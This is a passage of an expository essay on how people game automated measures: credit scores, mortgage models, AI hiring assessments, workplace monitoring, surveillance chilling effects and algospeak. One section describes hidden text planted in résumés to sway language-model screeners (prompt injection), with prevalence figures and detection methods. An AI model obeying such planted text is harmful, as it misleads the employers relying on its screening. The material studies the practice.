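FICO then changed its plan. Its next score still counted genuine authorised users, whom the company put at more than 50 million, according to *Credit Cards*, from the personal finance blog Consumerism Commentary. FICO hasn't disclosed how it tells them from strangers who pay to be added to an account. VantageScore, a rival score, originally ignored all authorised-user accounts. Experian's *Can Piggybacking Credit Help Me Get a Mortgage?* says that the latest versions of both scores give less weight to some of these accounts, and that paying to piggyback could in some cases count as bank fraud.

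### What people do when they see their score

People who watch their credit scores might try to raise them with tricks like these or by paying their bills. Homonoff and colleagues studied 406,994 customers of Sallie Mae, a student-loan company that put FICO scores on its website in June 2015. Each customer could log in to see her score and the two main reasons for it. The company emailed a random 90% or so of them that the scores were available and did not email the rest.

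A year later, 17.5% of the customers who got no emails had recently been at least 30 days late on an account. Among customers who got emails, that share was 0.7 percentage points lower, and scores were two-thirds of a point higher. These effects are small partly because the emails persuaded only another 8% of customers to look at the page. If the emails worked only by getting those people to look, and not also by, say, reminding customers to pay, then seeing the page cut their chance of a late payment by 9 percentage points and raised their scores by 8.2 points. A group whose emails stopped after three quarters did about as well a year later as the group that kept getting them, which supports that assumption.

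Most of this looks like improvement, because paying on time is very close to what the score predicts, and utilisation, which is easier to game, didn't change significantly. In a follow-up survey, customers who had been sent emails were less likely to overestimate their own scores, but knew no more about how to raise them. Fewer than 1% of the customers answered, so the survey is only suggestive. By the end of the second year, the difference in late payments was no longer statistically significant, though the gain in scores remained. A missed payment stays on file for years, so avoiding one may help a borrower's score long after her payment habits worsen.

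In a survey of 2,078 American adults that FICO commissioned in July 2026, 72% said they checked their credit scores at least several times a year, but 55% wrongly believed that carrying a small card balance helps. Anyone who acts on that belief pays interest without raising their score. This is a less skillful attempt at gaming than any in Ebrahimi and colleagues' survey on college admissions.

### How lenders gamed investors

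Models for predicting mortgage defaults failed badly in the American subprime crisis, and borrowers' tricks may have had little to do with it. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2009), in *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure*, blame a change in the information lenders collected. A lender can document a credit score, or the size of a loan relative to the value of the house. A loan officer can also learn facts that are hard to document, such as that an applicant is about to lose his job. Collecting such facts costs money, which a lender recoups only if it would bear the loss from a default. Lenders sold about 35% of subprime loans to investors in 1997–2000 and about 70% from 2001. The investors saw only the documented facts, so lenders had little reason to collect the rest.

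Suppose 100 applicants have a score of 620 and 20 of them would default. A loan officer interviews them all and turns away 15 of those 20, so 5 of the 85 loans, about 6%, default. When the lender starts to sell its loans, it skips the interviews and lends to all 100, and 20% default. No applicant's score has changed, so a model fitted to the earlier loans still predicts 6%.

The data fit this account. In 1997 credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained about 3% of the variation in subprime interest rates, and by 2006 they explained almost 50%, which suggests that lenders had stopped using much other information. Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans from 1997–2000 and applied it to later ones. For loans made in 2004, it predicted that about 6% would default within two years, and 13.9% did. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and small deposits, for whom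 an interview would have mattered most. Falling house prices explain part of the failure in the later years, but about half of the error remained after the researchers allowed for house prices and kept refitting the model to newer loans.

This is gaming by lenders because investors judged the loans by their paperwork, and the lenders let the quality of the loans get worse while the paperwork stayed the same. Someone who puts a step counter on a dog instead raises the step count without becoming more active.

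Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, doubt that explanation. They fitted models to each year's mortgages from 2004 to 2016 and used them to predict defaults in the other years. The predictions were often far off, even with machine learning and even for loans made after 2008, when private investors had almost stopped buying packages of subprime loans. They point instead to changes in the economy, which alter how likely a borrower with given figures is to default. Their evidence shows that default models can fail without this kind of gaming. But it doesn't rule out gaming by lenders in the early 2000s, because Rajan and colleagues' model was already missing defaults on loans made from 2001 to 2004, while house prices were rising.

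Lenders may now also be able to game credit scores by picking whichever one makes a borrower look safer. They used to need a FICO score for any mortgage backed by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies behind more than half the American mortgage market, but they can now choose VantageScore instead. VantageScore's *Mortgage Credit Score Competition vs. the Myth of "Credit Score Gaming"* (2026) dismisses the worry that lenders will choose scores this way, though the company gains business from the change.

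Suppose a lender picks the higher of two scores for the same borrower, where each score is equally likely to be 20 points too high or 20 too low and the two errors are unrelated. The score it picks will be too high three times out of four, and on average it will be 10 points too high. If every lender did this, investors could subtract 10 from each score, but if only some did, investors couldn't tell which scores to correct.

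### Drift or loss of ranking

The average FICO score rose from 706 in April 2019 to 718 in April 2023, then fell to 714 by April 2026. A general rise doesn't necessarily make scores less useful, because a lender can raise its cutoff by the same amount and approve the same people. Scores become less useful when some people game them more than others, as in Frankel and Kartik's model. For example, one person with little credit history might pay to be added to a stranger's credit account, while another who is just as safe doesn't.

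Lenders use "FICO drift" to mean a change in the risk at a given score. Early in the pandemic, according to FICO, borrowers at each score became more likely to repay because government payments and lenient lenders kept defaults low. They became less likely to repay as that help ended. Gaming is a poor explanation for this, because it would have made a given score riskier from the start. VantageScore's *The Dangerous Myth of “Credit Score Inflation”* (2023) also says that the default risk at a given VantageScore changes with the economy.

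In broad terms, FICO scores have continued to rank borrowers by risk. In FICO's figures for credit cards, more than half of the accounts in the lowest score band (300 to 549) fell at least 90 days behind in the following year, both in 2008–09 and in 2025–26. The share was a little over 5% in the 650 to 699 band and 0.2% in the top band (750 to 850) in both periods.

These are a company's figures for its own product, and the bands could stay in order while the score got worse at separating people within each one. Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistics for the same score over 20 years would be a better test, but the current dispute over mortgage scores hasn't produced them. FICO's *Industry Concerns* page promotes an "Independent Study" by Milliman, which FICO commissioned, but that study compares FICO's newest score with VantageScore's, not with how well FICO scores predicted in the past.

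Still, a score that had lost most of its information couldn't separate accounts this well. Scores have most likely drifted with the economy but kept most of their ability to rank borrowers. Gaming by borrowers probably does the most damage among people with few accounts or short credit histories, because a single account can change their scores so much. According to FICO, about 22% of people who score between 620 and 679 are in that group, and 620 is a common minimum for a mortgage.

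## Performing for automated assessors in hiring and at work

Employers use software to rank résumés, score recorded interviews and check whether remote staff are working. The target trait is how well someone would do a job, or is doing it. A borrower can look up what goes into a credit score, but a job applicant usually has to guess what the software measures. Applicants and employees respond to what they think it measures, and they are often wrong.

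### Sounding analytical for a machine

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. In most of the studies, participants were told at random that either an AI or a person would assess them, usually without learning what the assessor valued. Those who expected an AI described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than those who expected a person. The table gives the main results. The effect size *d* is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

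| Setting | People | Measure | AI assessor | Human assessor | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance job on Upwork | 278 | Self-rating, 1 (intuitive) to 7 (analytical) | 4.41 | 4.02 | 0.25 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | Analytical approach, 1 to 7 | 6.00 | 5.59 | 0.44 |
| Same application | 513 | Intuitive approach, 1 to 7 | 4.20 | 4.82 | −0.43 |
| Imagined job application | 1,166 | Self-rating, 1 (thinking) to 7 (feeling) | 2.54 | 3.00 | −0.30 |
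| Self-description in two stages, first stage | 1,138 | Analytical approach, 1 to 7 | 5.85 | 5.60 | 0.26 |

The Upwork freelancers were applying for a real job as an event planner, but the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment on the site. In a better test with something at stake, 1,789 people ranked four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them. The ranking decided who could join a pool of research participants. If someone mixes the two kinds evenly, the ranks of the analytical attributes add up to 18. The median total was 18 when people expected a human assessor and 16 when they expected an algorithm, a small shift equivalent to two analytical attributes each moving up one place.

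In the two-stage study, a third group described themselves without any assessment and averaged 5.42 on the analytical scale. If those answers were roughly honest, people's self-descriptions moved 0.18 points away from the truth under a human assessor and 0.43 points under an AI. All these measures are self-descriptions and don't show that anyone thought more analytically, so the change looks like gaming rather than improvement.

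In the same study, participants answered twice, at least four days apart, and some faced an AI on one occasion and a human on the other. Goergen and colleagues calculated that if an employer accepted anyone scoring above 6, 27% of all participants would get the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (Petrova, 2026) reports this as more than a quarter of the people who passed under AI assessment, which is a different claim. If 500 out of 1,000 people passed under AI assessment, for example, 27% of all participants would be 270 people, or more than half of those who passed.

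The 27% is also too high an estimate of the assessor's effect. Some people would give different answers on two occasions even with the same assessor, and a cutoff of 6 is close to the average score, where small changes move the most people across it. The article reports similar patterns with other cutoffs. But its main text doesn't give the share of people who would pass only under human assessment, which would show how much of the 27% is ordinary inconsistency.

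People seem to change their answers because of a stereotype about machines. In the college study, participants expected an AI assessor to prioritise analytical qualities more than a human assessor would, with average ratings of 5.79 and 4.19. In a later experiment, some participants first wrote about why an algorithm might be good at the opposite of what they expected. They then ranked their attributes much as people with a human assessor did. Participants who were asked why an algorithm might focus on emotion and intuition presented themselves as more intuitive than the human-assessed group did. Many people quit at these writing tasks, so the groups were no longer strictly comparable, but both results fit the stereotype explanation.

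Knowing more about AI made no significant difference to the effect, but younger people adjusted more. If an employer subtracted the average shift from everyone's score, younger applicants would still look slightly too analytical and older ones not analytical enough. Telling applicants that an AI would screen them but a human would make the final decision roughly halved the effect.

Evidence from real hiring is more limited. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 applicants who had taken a game-based test from the recruitment company Equalture. Applicants who suspected that an algorithm was assessing them reported adjusting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12. Laws in the European Union, Illinois and New York City now require employers to tell applicants about some uses of AI. If an employer says only that AI is involved, applicants are left to rely on the stereotype.

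### Smiling at software that reads a transcript

Many employers now ask applicants to record answers to fixed questions without an interviewer. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) examines Reddit discussions of these interviews and conversations with 17 people who had taken them. Nine of the 17 said they had planted keywords in their answers. Five had exaggerated their energy or expressions, such as by forcing a smile or holding eye contact, because they assumed the software was tracking them. One prepared "like a hackathon", with a calm face, a steady voice and keywords ready. The interviewees were volunteers, and several of the Reddit forums are for swapping interview tips, so the study can't show how common these tactics are.

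On at least one major interview platform, smiling does not affect an applicant's AI score. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, studied a service that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies used at the time. Its AI tool turns each recording into text and scores only the text, for communication and for qualities such as adaptability and composure. The applicant's face and tone of voice do not count, though a human recruiter who watched the video might still like the smile.

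Applicants have some reason to suspect that software is judging their faces. Reddit users discussed a lawsuit that accused a company of secretly scoring applicants' facial expressions. Researchers continue to develop such software, although European law now largely bans emotion recognition at work. *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) reports that software analyzing faces and head movements recognized these behaviors better than human interviewers did. The study relied on applicants' own questionnaire answers to establish whether they had lied, and some may have been reluctant to admit it because their invitations to take part came from the HR department.

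Some performances can make the record more accurate. One non-native English speaker said he put on an American accent so that the software would transcribe him correctly. If it worked, the transcript was closer to what he had said, so he was correcting an error, like Cofone and Strandburg's swimmer.

Performing also takes more effort for some applicants than for others. A participant with ADHD spent more time preparing how to act than how to answer, and wondered whether to pause, smile or look at the lens throughout. Another participant said masking an accent was stressful in itself. If a system does score eye contact, the score partly reflects how hard an applicant finds it to look at a camera.

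Some applicants drop out of the hiring process. Avery, Ip and colleagues advertised real technology jobs and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Of those who only had to click a link to confirm their interest, 85% did so. Of the only 94 people invited to a live online interview, 68% took part. Only 40% of those asked to record an interview completed it, and most of those with the best résumé scores did not. Telling applicants that AI rather than people would judge the recording lowered completion by about 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance, so most of those who dropped out were avoiding the recorded format rather than the AI. These results count against Cofone and Strandburg's argument that people who want a job have to submit to the assessment.

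An AI and recruiters both scored interviews with 1,019 people, and the AI's scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting success a year later. Success meant having a new job, having left unemployment or holding a senior post, mostly according to LinkedIn. However much these applicants performed, their answers still contained a good deal of information. But the outcomes partly measure skill at getting hired. Someone who performs well for one company's software may also do well with the next company's, whether or not she is good at the work.

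A larger experiment measured outcomes closer to job performance. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of recruitment systems, describes a study by Jabarian and Henkel in which a firm randomly assigned 67,056 eligible applications to an AI interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between them. The AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and more of them staying in the short term. This supports using AI to conduct interviews, but human recruiters still judged the interviews and made the decisions, so the study didn't test how well AI evaluates applicants.

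### Writing captions for ChatGPT

In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) tested whether people do a paid task differently when they expect an AI to judge it. They hired 208 people online to write captions of 150 to 400 characters for 20 photographs of daily life. They told 105 that ChatGPT would grade the captions on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were, and told the other 103 that a graduate student would. Everyone earned $8, plus $1 for each caption ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. ChatGPT and three graduate students then graded all the captions, regardless of what the writers had been told.

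| | Writers expecting ChatGPT | Writers expecting a human |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 251 characters | 229 characters |
| Average time per caption | 85 seconds | 94 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 20.1% | 10.4% |
| ChatGPT's average grade, out of 9 | 6.05 | 6.32 |
| Graduate students' average grade, out of 9 | 5.07 | 4.97 |

The researchers used pasting as their main sign that a writer had used an outside tool such as ChatGPT. Pasting rose by 9.7 percentage points. It also accounts for the difference in speed, because captions without pasted text took almost three times as long.

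The increase in pasting is less certain than thousands of captions might suggest, because 26 writers produced more than 70% of all the pasted captions. Each of them pasted text into at least 18 of their 20 captions. The groups differ by about 200 pasted captions, which ten extra habitual pasters could account for.

ChatGPT gave higher grades to the captions written for a human, while the graduate students gave slightly higher grades to the captions written for ChatGPT, which were longer and more often pasted. When Almog and colleagues compared captions of equal length, both ChatGPT and the students gave lower grades to the captions written for ChatGPT, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation.

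That comparison needs care because the judge also affected caption length. A 240-character caption is shorter than average for the ChatGPT group but longer than average for the human group, so comparing captions of that length may mean comparing less thorough writers from the ChatGPT group with more thorough writers from the human group. The ChatGPT group could then look worse even if the choice of judge had no effect on quality. The evidence that people wrote more for ChatGPT is stronger than the evidence that they wrote worse.

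The design rules out several explanations. The researchers assigned the judges at random, so a preference for working for a machine can't explain the difference between the groups. Writers didn't know that other people had a different judge, so they weren't reacting to the contrast. Expecting ChatGPT to be lenient also gave them no reason to try less hard, because they were competing for the top 30% rather than trying to reach a fixed pass mark, and a lenient judge would help their rivals just as much. Outside tools can't easily explain the lower quality either, because the graduate students gave pasted captions higher grades.

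The design does not show what writers thought each judge would like, but Almog and colleagues suggest that they may have expected humans to prefer concise captions. If so, they were wrong, because an extra 100 characters raised the grades given by the graduate students by about one point and those given by ChatGPT by only half a point. People may also care more about a person's approval. When asked how happy a high score made them, apart from the money, writers with a human judge averaged 4.41 out of 5, and writers with ChatGPT as the judge averaged 4.09.

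Employers have a strong reason to accept some loss of quality. Grading all the captions with ChatGPT cost $11.67 plus a day's programming, while paying the graduate students to grade them cost $6,480.

### Résumés written for software

A common kind of résumé screener compares the résumé with the job advertisement. The one that Avery, Ip and colleagues used gives a score from 0 to 100, with extra points if the résumé lists a skill named in the advertisement, such as Python. A programmer who knows Python but forgot to mention it can make her score more accurate by adding the word, but someone who has never used Python can add it just as easily, so the word alone is weak evidence of who can program.

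False claims of this kind are probably common. *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, cites survey evidence that most applicants admit to claiming in-demand skills they lack. Language models have made tailoring applications even easier, which has already reduced the value of cover letters. One autistic Reddit user in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* reported getting no replies to applications written without AI, and callbacks after using it to polish the wording. This is only one person's experience, but it shows why someone who doesn't want to deceive employers might still use AI.

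Some résumés also contain text that people can't see on the page but software extracts and reads. Security researchers call this *prompt injection* when the text is meant to change how a language model handles a document. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also applies the term to subtle self-promotion that adds no qualifications but is meant to influence the model.

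*Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) searched 196,682 résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged hidden text in 2,030, about 1%. Over 90% of the hidden text consisted of skills, experience or other job-related content rather than commands to the software. Applicants were already hiding text in 2019 to get past simpler keyword searches, before employers commonly used language models.

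The true share of résumés with hidden text could be above or below 1%, although the researchers call that figure a lower bound. About 14% of the résumés their program flags are false alarms. They found no hidden text in 100 résumés that neither of their two detection methods had flagged, but a sample of that size would contain none more than a third of the time even if 1% of such résumés had some.

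The share of résumés with hidden text in employers' applicant databases was 0.6% to 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by late 2025. Kingery (2026), in *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, reports that the number of such résumés rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. Both can be true, because hireEZ was receiving many more résumés. Its staff had more hidden text to deal with even though the average applicant was no more likely to use it.

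One survey gives a much higher figure. According to Fortune (2025), 41% of American job seekers told the hiring-software company Greenhouse that they had used hidden text or similar tricks. Greenhouse has a commercial interest in the problem, and respondents may have understood the question loosely. The figures also aren't directly comparable, because Greenhouse surveyed people and Zhang and colleagues counted résumés. If 41% of applicants each hid text in one résumé out of 40, about 1% of résumés would contain it.

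Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether hidden text helps anyone get an interview. Recruiters quoted by Rumage (2025), in *Your AI Resume Hacks Probably Won’t Fool Hiring Algorithms*, say it doesn't and may prevent applicants from getting one. But recruiters are in a poor position to judge, because they may notice only the tricks that fail.

Employers can catch hidden text by comparing an image of the page with the words the software extracts from it. In one test, two general-purpose detectors that look for suspicious commands found only 5% and 7% of the altered résumés, because a list of skills looks innocent as plain text. Hidden text suggests that an applicant was dishonest, but Kingery notes that some applicants may have used a template without knowing it contained any.

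### Keyboards and dispatch systems

Employers who can't see their staff sometimes treat keyboard activity as a sign that they are working. It is a weak sign, because people can press keys without working, and an employee who spends an hour on the phone or reading a report may look idle. British police forces have dealt with several cases of *key jamming*, the practice of holding down a key, often with an object, so that a computer appears to be in use.

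One detective in Durham used key jamming to fake activity on 38 occasions over 12 days. HR Grapevine's *Ex-detective caught faking work by 'key jamming' while WFH* (2025) reports that he was pretending to work for 45 of the 85 hours he was logged in. A simple count of active hours would have missed this, but Slashdot's *A UK Police Force Suspends Working From Home* quotes evidence of long periods in which the only activity was single keystrokes, such as repeated presses of "H". The deception took almost no effort as long as nobody checked which keys he was pressing.

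Greater Manchester Police's *Misconduct investigation into 26 staff and officers following anti-corruption investigation* (2025) describes a search for abnormal keystrokes on the force's own devices. The 26 people under investigation are about 0.2% of a workforce of 12,677. HR Grapevine's *'Keyboard jamming'* (2026) cites reports that UK police forces had sacked or forced out more than 50 people for keyboard jamming in three years. These figures include only people whom employers caught or suspected, so they don't show how common the practice is. Police officers may also do it less than other office workers because they can lose their careers over dishonesty.

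Software also manages drivers and couriers who get their jobs through an app. Goergen and colleagues cite research by Bucher, Schou and Waldkirch (2021) on gig workers who "pacify" the algorithm by complying in advance with what they think it requires. Drivers can also try to mislead a dispatch system together, which works differently because the system relies on a total across drivers rather than one person's record.

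Suppose an app raises fares at an airport when few drivers are logged in. If 60 of the 80 drivers waiting there log out, the software infers a shortage and raises the fare from $20 to $30. The drivers then log back in and take the higher-priced trips. One driver logging out alone would barely change the number available. But once the others have logged out, each driver does best by staying logged in and taking the first $30 fare, so the plan depends on trust or a way to check who has cheated. The company can also defeat the plan by waiting a few minutes before changing the fare, or by using location data to see that the drivers never left.

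## Self-censorship and coded language on watched platforms

Social media users lose very little by deleting a sentence before anyone reads it, whereas job applicants who refuse an assessment usually lose the job. A *chilling effect* occurs when people hold back lawful speech or behaviour because they think someone is watching. It is hard to study because it leaves no record of what they would otherwise have said.

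A woman who writes a post about her depression and then deletes it may be worried about what her aunt will think, about an official who might read it one day, or about software that could label her a risky customer. The reason matters because each fear has a different remedy. She can hide the post from her aunt with a privacy setting. That won't stop a government with access to the platform's servers, though an anonymous account might. If she fears only the software, she may be able to fool it by misspelling "depression".

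### Unsent posts on Facebook

Das and Kramer (2013), in *Self-Censorship on Facebook*, counted posts and comments that people began to write but didn't share. Their research, done at Facebook, covered 3.9 million English-speaking users in the United States and Britain over 17 days in July 2012. They treated a post or comment as self-censored if the user typed at least five characters but didn't share the text within ten minutes. They recorded that text had been typed, but not what it said.

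In that time, 71% of users held back at least one post or comment. They abandoned 33% of the posts they started and 13% of the comments. The rate was 38% for posts to groups, 34% for status updates and 25% for posts on a friend's page.

These rates are rough. They include people who were interrupted before posting and people who took more than ten minutes to share a post, but they leave out anyone who thought of something to say and never typed it. Das and Kramer accept that the figures are probably too high, but still think self-censorship is common.

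Most of this self-censorship probably had to do with other people. Users with more separate circles of friends abandoned more posts, perhaps because a status update has to suit colleagues, relatives and old schoolmates at once. Das and Kramer also cite a diary study in which 18 Facebook users explained what they had held back. They didn't want to start arguments, offend people, bore them or give the wrong impression of themselves, and sometimes posting was inconvenient. None of these reasons involves a government or an algorithm. But Das and Kramer couldn't check the motives of their own 3.9 million users, and they collected their data almost a year before the best-known disclosures about internet surveillance.

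The study also shows that deleting a draft doesn't hide everything from the platform. Facebook could tell that someone had typed something and decided not to post it, and that could itself serve as a cue.

### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden about mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA). The surveillance was already years old, but the public now knew about it, so researchers could compare what people read and searched for before and after the leaks.

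Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) looked at 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He chose them from a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He totaled their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 and fitted separate trend lines to the months before and after the disclosures. If the second line starts well below the end of the first, views dropped suddenly, and if its slope is different, the change may have lasted.

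Views dropped by 853,586 a month at the break, almost 30% of the total for May 2013. The size of the drop depends heavily on the article on Hamas, which drew many readers during the wars in Gaza in November 2012 and July 2014. Without that article, the immediate drop was just under 20%. The evidence for a lasting effect also depends on whether the article is included. With it, the slope didn't change significantly, but without it, a rise of about 30,000 views a month turned into a fall of about 33,000. Leaving the article out is reasonable because the wars obviously caused the spikes, but news events affect the other 47 articles too.

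Penney's work became evidence in a lawsuit against the NSA by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and the US government hired a statistician to criticise it. His report, *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (Salzberg, 2019), reports that 35 of the 48 articles had their busiest month before May 2013, and only two had it in May. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because an article's monthly views could jump from 10,000 to 30,000 in November 2012 because of a news story and still fall from 10,000 to 8,000 when the Snowden story broke.

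Salzberg's better point is that Penney's model assumes a break in June and doesn't test other dates. When Salzberg moved the break to May, the model showed one there too. Without the Hamas page, total views peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, so readers may have lost interest in terrorism as news coverage faded. The articles Penney used for comparison had also followed different trends before June, which makes them a poor guide to what would have happened without the disclosures.

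Penney (2019), in *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney*, rejects the Boston explanation. He points out that the four articles Salzberg singled out, on Pakistan, Iran, Nigeria and Afghanistan, were among those that survey respondents had rated least sensitive. Views of the four most sensitive articles, on improvised explosive devices, dirty bombs, car bombs and ammonium nitrate, rose until June 2013 and then fell. This is useful evidence because a chilling effect should be strongest for these articles, but people also look up these subjects after a bombing. Readers had another reason to look up ammonium nitrate in April, because a Texas fertiliser plant that stored it exploded two days after the Boston attack. Penney replaced that month's figure with the average of March and May, and the pattern remained.

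Salzberg also reports that views in 2015–2018 were often back at their earlier levels, which would count against a permanent effect. But his figures may not be comparable with Penney's. *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017), a review in Wikipedia's community newspaper, the Signpost, praises Penney's care but notes that he counted only views from desktop computers. Salzberg's later figures cover all platforms, including phones, so views could seem to recover even if the desktop readers never came back. The move to phones could also explain some of the decline that Penney found after June 2013, though not a sudden drop.

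The lawsuit ended in February 2023, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it, according to the ACLU's *Wikimedia v. NSA*. The data are consistent with a chilling effect in mid-2013, but the Boston bombing makes the size of the effect hard to estimate.

*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015) has a stronger design because it compares sensitive and less sensitive searches in the same weeks. It uses Google's figures for 282 search terms in the United States and ten of its trading partners throughout 2013. Almost 6,000 online workers each rated one term, partly on how likely it was to get them into trouble with the US government.

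After the disclosures, searches for terms rated more likely than average to cause trouble with the government fell by about two points relative to other terms, on an index where the average term scored 13. The fall was 3.3 points in the United States and 1.9 elsewhere. Marthews and Tucker describe the overall effect as a drop of roughly 10%. They found no such change around the same date in 2012, so the time of year doesn't explain it.

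Their estimate has changed between versions. In a summary published by Wittes (2014), *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker put the fall in the US at around 5%. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called the change small but definite, and said it was a wild exaggeration to claim that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words.

The comparison terms may have made the fall look larger than it was. Fifty of them came from Google's list of the top searches of 2013, compiled that December, which could include topics that became popular only after June. Searches for those topics would rise in the second half of the year, making searches for everything else seem to fall by comparison. The test on 2012 wouldn't reveal this problem, because people had no special reason to search for those topics that year. But the problem can't account for the whole result,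 since searches for sensitive terms also fell in a simple before-and-after comparison.

Some people may also have switched search engines instead of giving up the search. At the end of 2013, DuckDuckGo, a private alternative, had only 0.4% of Google's traffic. That is too little to explain a 10% fall unless the people who switched had been doing an unusually large share of the sensitive searches.

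Marthews and Tucker also cite a November 2013 survey by the writers' organisation PEN, in which 28% of responding members said they had censored themselves because of the disclosures. Writers who answer a survey about censorship probably worry about it more than most people, so the national rate was probably lower.

### Visa checks and chatbots

The studies of the 2013 NSA disclosures can't separate fear of officials from fear of software, because the agency's surveillance involved both. An experiment can separate them by randomly telling participants that either a human or an AI will judge them. In Goergen and colleagues' hiring experiments, people who expected an AI to assess them described themselves as more analytical than people who expected a human. But those participants had to describe themselves to have a chance of being chosen, whereas a social media user who doesn't know what the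 software is looking for can stay silent.

Since June 2025 the United States has told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their social media profiles public so that officials can review them. An applicant doesn't know whether a person or a program will read her posts first, or which opinions will count against her. She also has more at stake than a Wikipedia reader in 2013, because an official is about to decide on her visa. She could delete everything, but an empty account might look suspicious, as missing tracker data might to an insurer. It may be safer to delete the political posts and keep the holiday photos, which leaves the official with a record that looks complete.

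Friends don't see what a user tells a chatbot, so the main fear on Facebook largely disappears. Users may still worry about who can get access to the conversation and what the company's software will infer from it. Web searches suggest what they might leave out. According to Tucker's summary, people outside the United States also searched less for personally sensitive terms, such as "eating disorder", after the disclosures.

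That result may not carry over directly to chatbots, because leaving something out of a conversation can immediately make the answer worse. A man who asks about chest pain without mentioning that he took cocaine may get the wrong advice. He could get better advice by saying he is asking for a friend, but the company's record would then attribute the cocaine use to someone else. Either way, the chatbot company has a misleading record, whereas a web search he decided against would have left no record.

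### A view held by 40% that looks like 25%

Suppose 40 people in a group of 100 hold an unpopular view. Half of those 40 keep quiet, and everyone else speaks. A program that counts opinions finds 20 people for the view and 60 against it, so the view appears to have 25% support.

A larger sample doesn't help. In a group of a million people who behave the same way, the program finds 200,000 for and 600,000 against, which is still 25% in favor. The usual margin of error shrinks from more than 9 percentage points to about 0.1, so the analyst becomes much more confident in the wrong answer. That margin covers only chance differences in who is sampled, not the possibility that people with one opinion are less likely to speak.

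The analyst can't work out the true figure from the posts alone. If a share *p* of the population holds the view and a fraction *s* of those people speak, the apparent support is

ps / (ps + 1 − p).

With *p* = 0.4 and *s* = 0.5, this gives 25%. It also gives 25% if a quarter of people hold the view and all of them speak, or if half hold it and a third of them speak. The view is much more common in some of these populations than in others, but the same share of posts expresses it in each.

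People don't all self-censor at the same rate, so a single correction would still undercount the views of the groups that hold back most. Penney (2017), in *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online*, found that younger people and women were more likely to hold back. Some people also held back because someone in their social network had received a legal notice, even though they had not.

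The analyst needs different data, collected in a way that gives people less reason to hide their views. One method is to show half of a survey sample four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a sensitive one. Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, so in most cases nobody can tell which ones they agree with. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.4, about 40% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

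Some people go further than silence and say the opposite of what they think. The economist Timur Kuran calls this *preference falsification* in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). If the 20 silent people in the example publicly backed the majority, the view would appear to have 20% support instead of 25%. Penney likewise argues in his later book that chilling effects produce conformity as well as silence. Chen discusses the book in *Book Review*.

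Kuran's theory also explains how public opinion can change suddenly. Imagine ten people who all privately oppose a government. One will say so regardless of what the others do. Two will speak once two others have, another once three have, and so on up to the last person, who waits for nine. Only the first person speaks, because nobody is willing to be second. Now suppose one of the two people waiting for two others becomes slightly braver and will speak after one. He speaks, which is enough for the next person, and soon all ten are speaking. Visible opposition has risen from 10% to 100% because one person became braver, although nobody's private opinion changed. Governments that judge opinion by public behaviour can therefore miss a coming revolt.

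### Coded spellings and substitute words

People who fear only the moderation software can disguise their words instead of keeping quiet. Social media users write "unalive" for "kill", "seggs" for "sex" and "corn" for "porn" because they believe the ordinary words will get a post removed or shown to fewer people. This is usually called *algospeak*. Unlike a criminal code, which is meant to confuse outsiders, algospeak has to make sense to a broad audience while getting past the platform's moderation software, as *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) explains.

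Those two aims conflict. The table uses invented numbers for a post about suicide that could reach 1,000 people.

| Wording | Chance of getting past the software | Readers who would understand | Average number who see and understand it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Suicide" | 10% | 100% | 100 |
| A well-known substitute | 80% | 90% | 720 |
| A newly invented code | 100% | 5% | 50 |

The well-known substitute works best until the platform learns it. If only 20% of posts using it then get through, the average falls from 720 to 180 and users need another word. Hardly anyone understands the new word at first. It spreads as people work out its meaning from context and copy it, but each copy also gives the platform another example to learn from. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* describes a continuous spiral of this kind and warns that malicious bots built on language models can now take part. A bot can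 try another word without waiting for the last one to catch on.

Users often can't tell whether the rule they fear exists. Suppose a woman's videos usually get between 500 and 5,000 views. She says "suicide" in one, gets 600 views and blames the word. She says "unalive" in the next and gets 2,000. This seems to prove her right, but both numbers are normal for her. Other users copy her because changing a word is easy and testing the rule might lose them viewers. The popularity of a substitute is therefore poor evidence that a platform penalises the original. Some people now say "unalive" even in ordinary conversation, where there is no filter to avoid.

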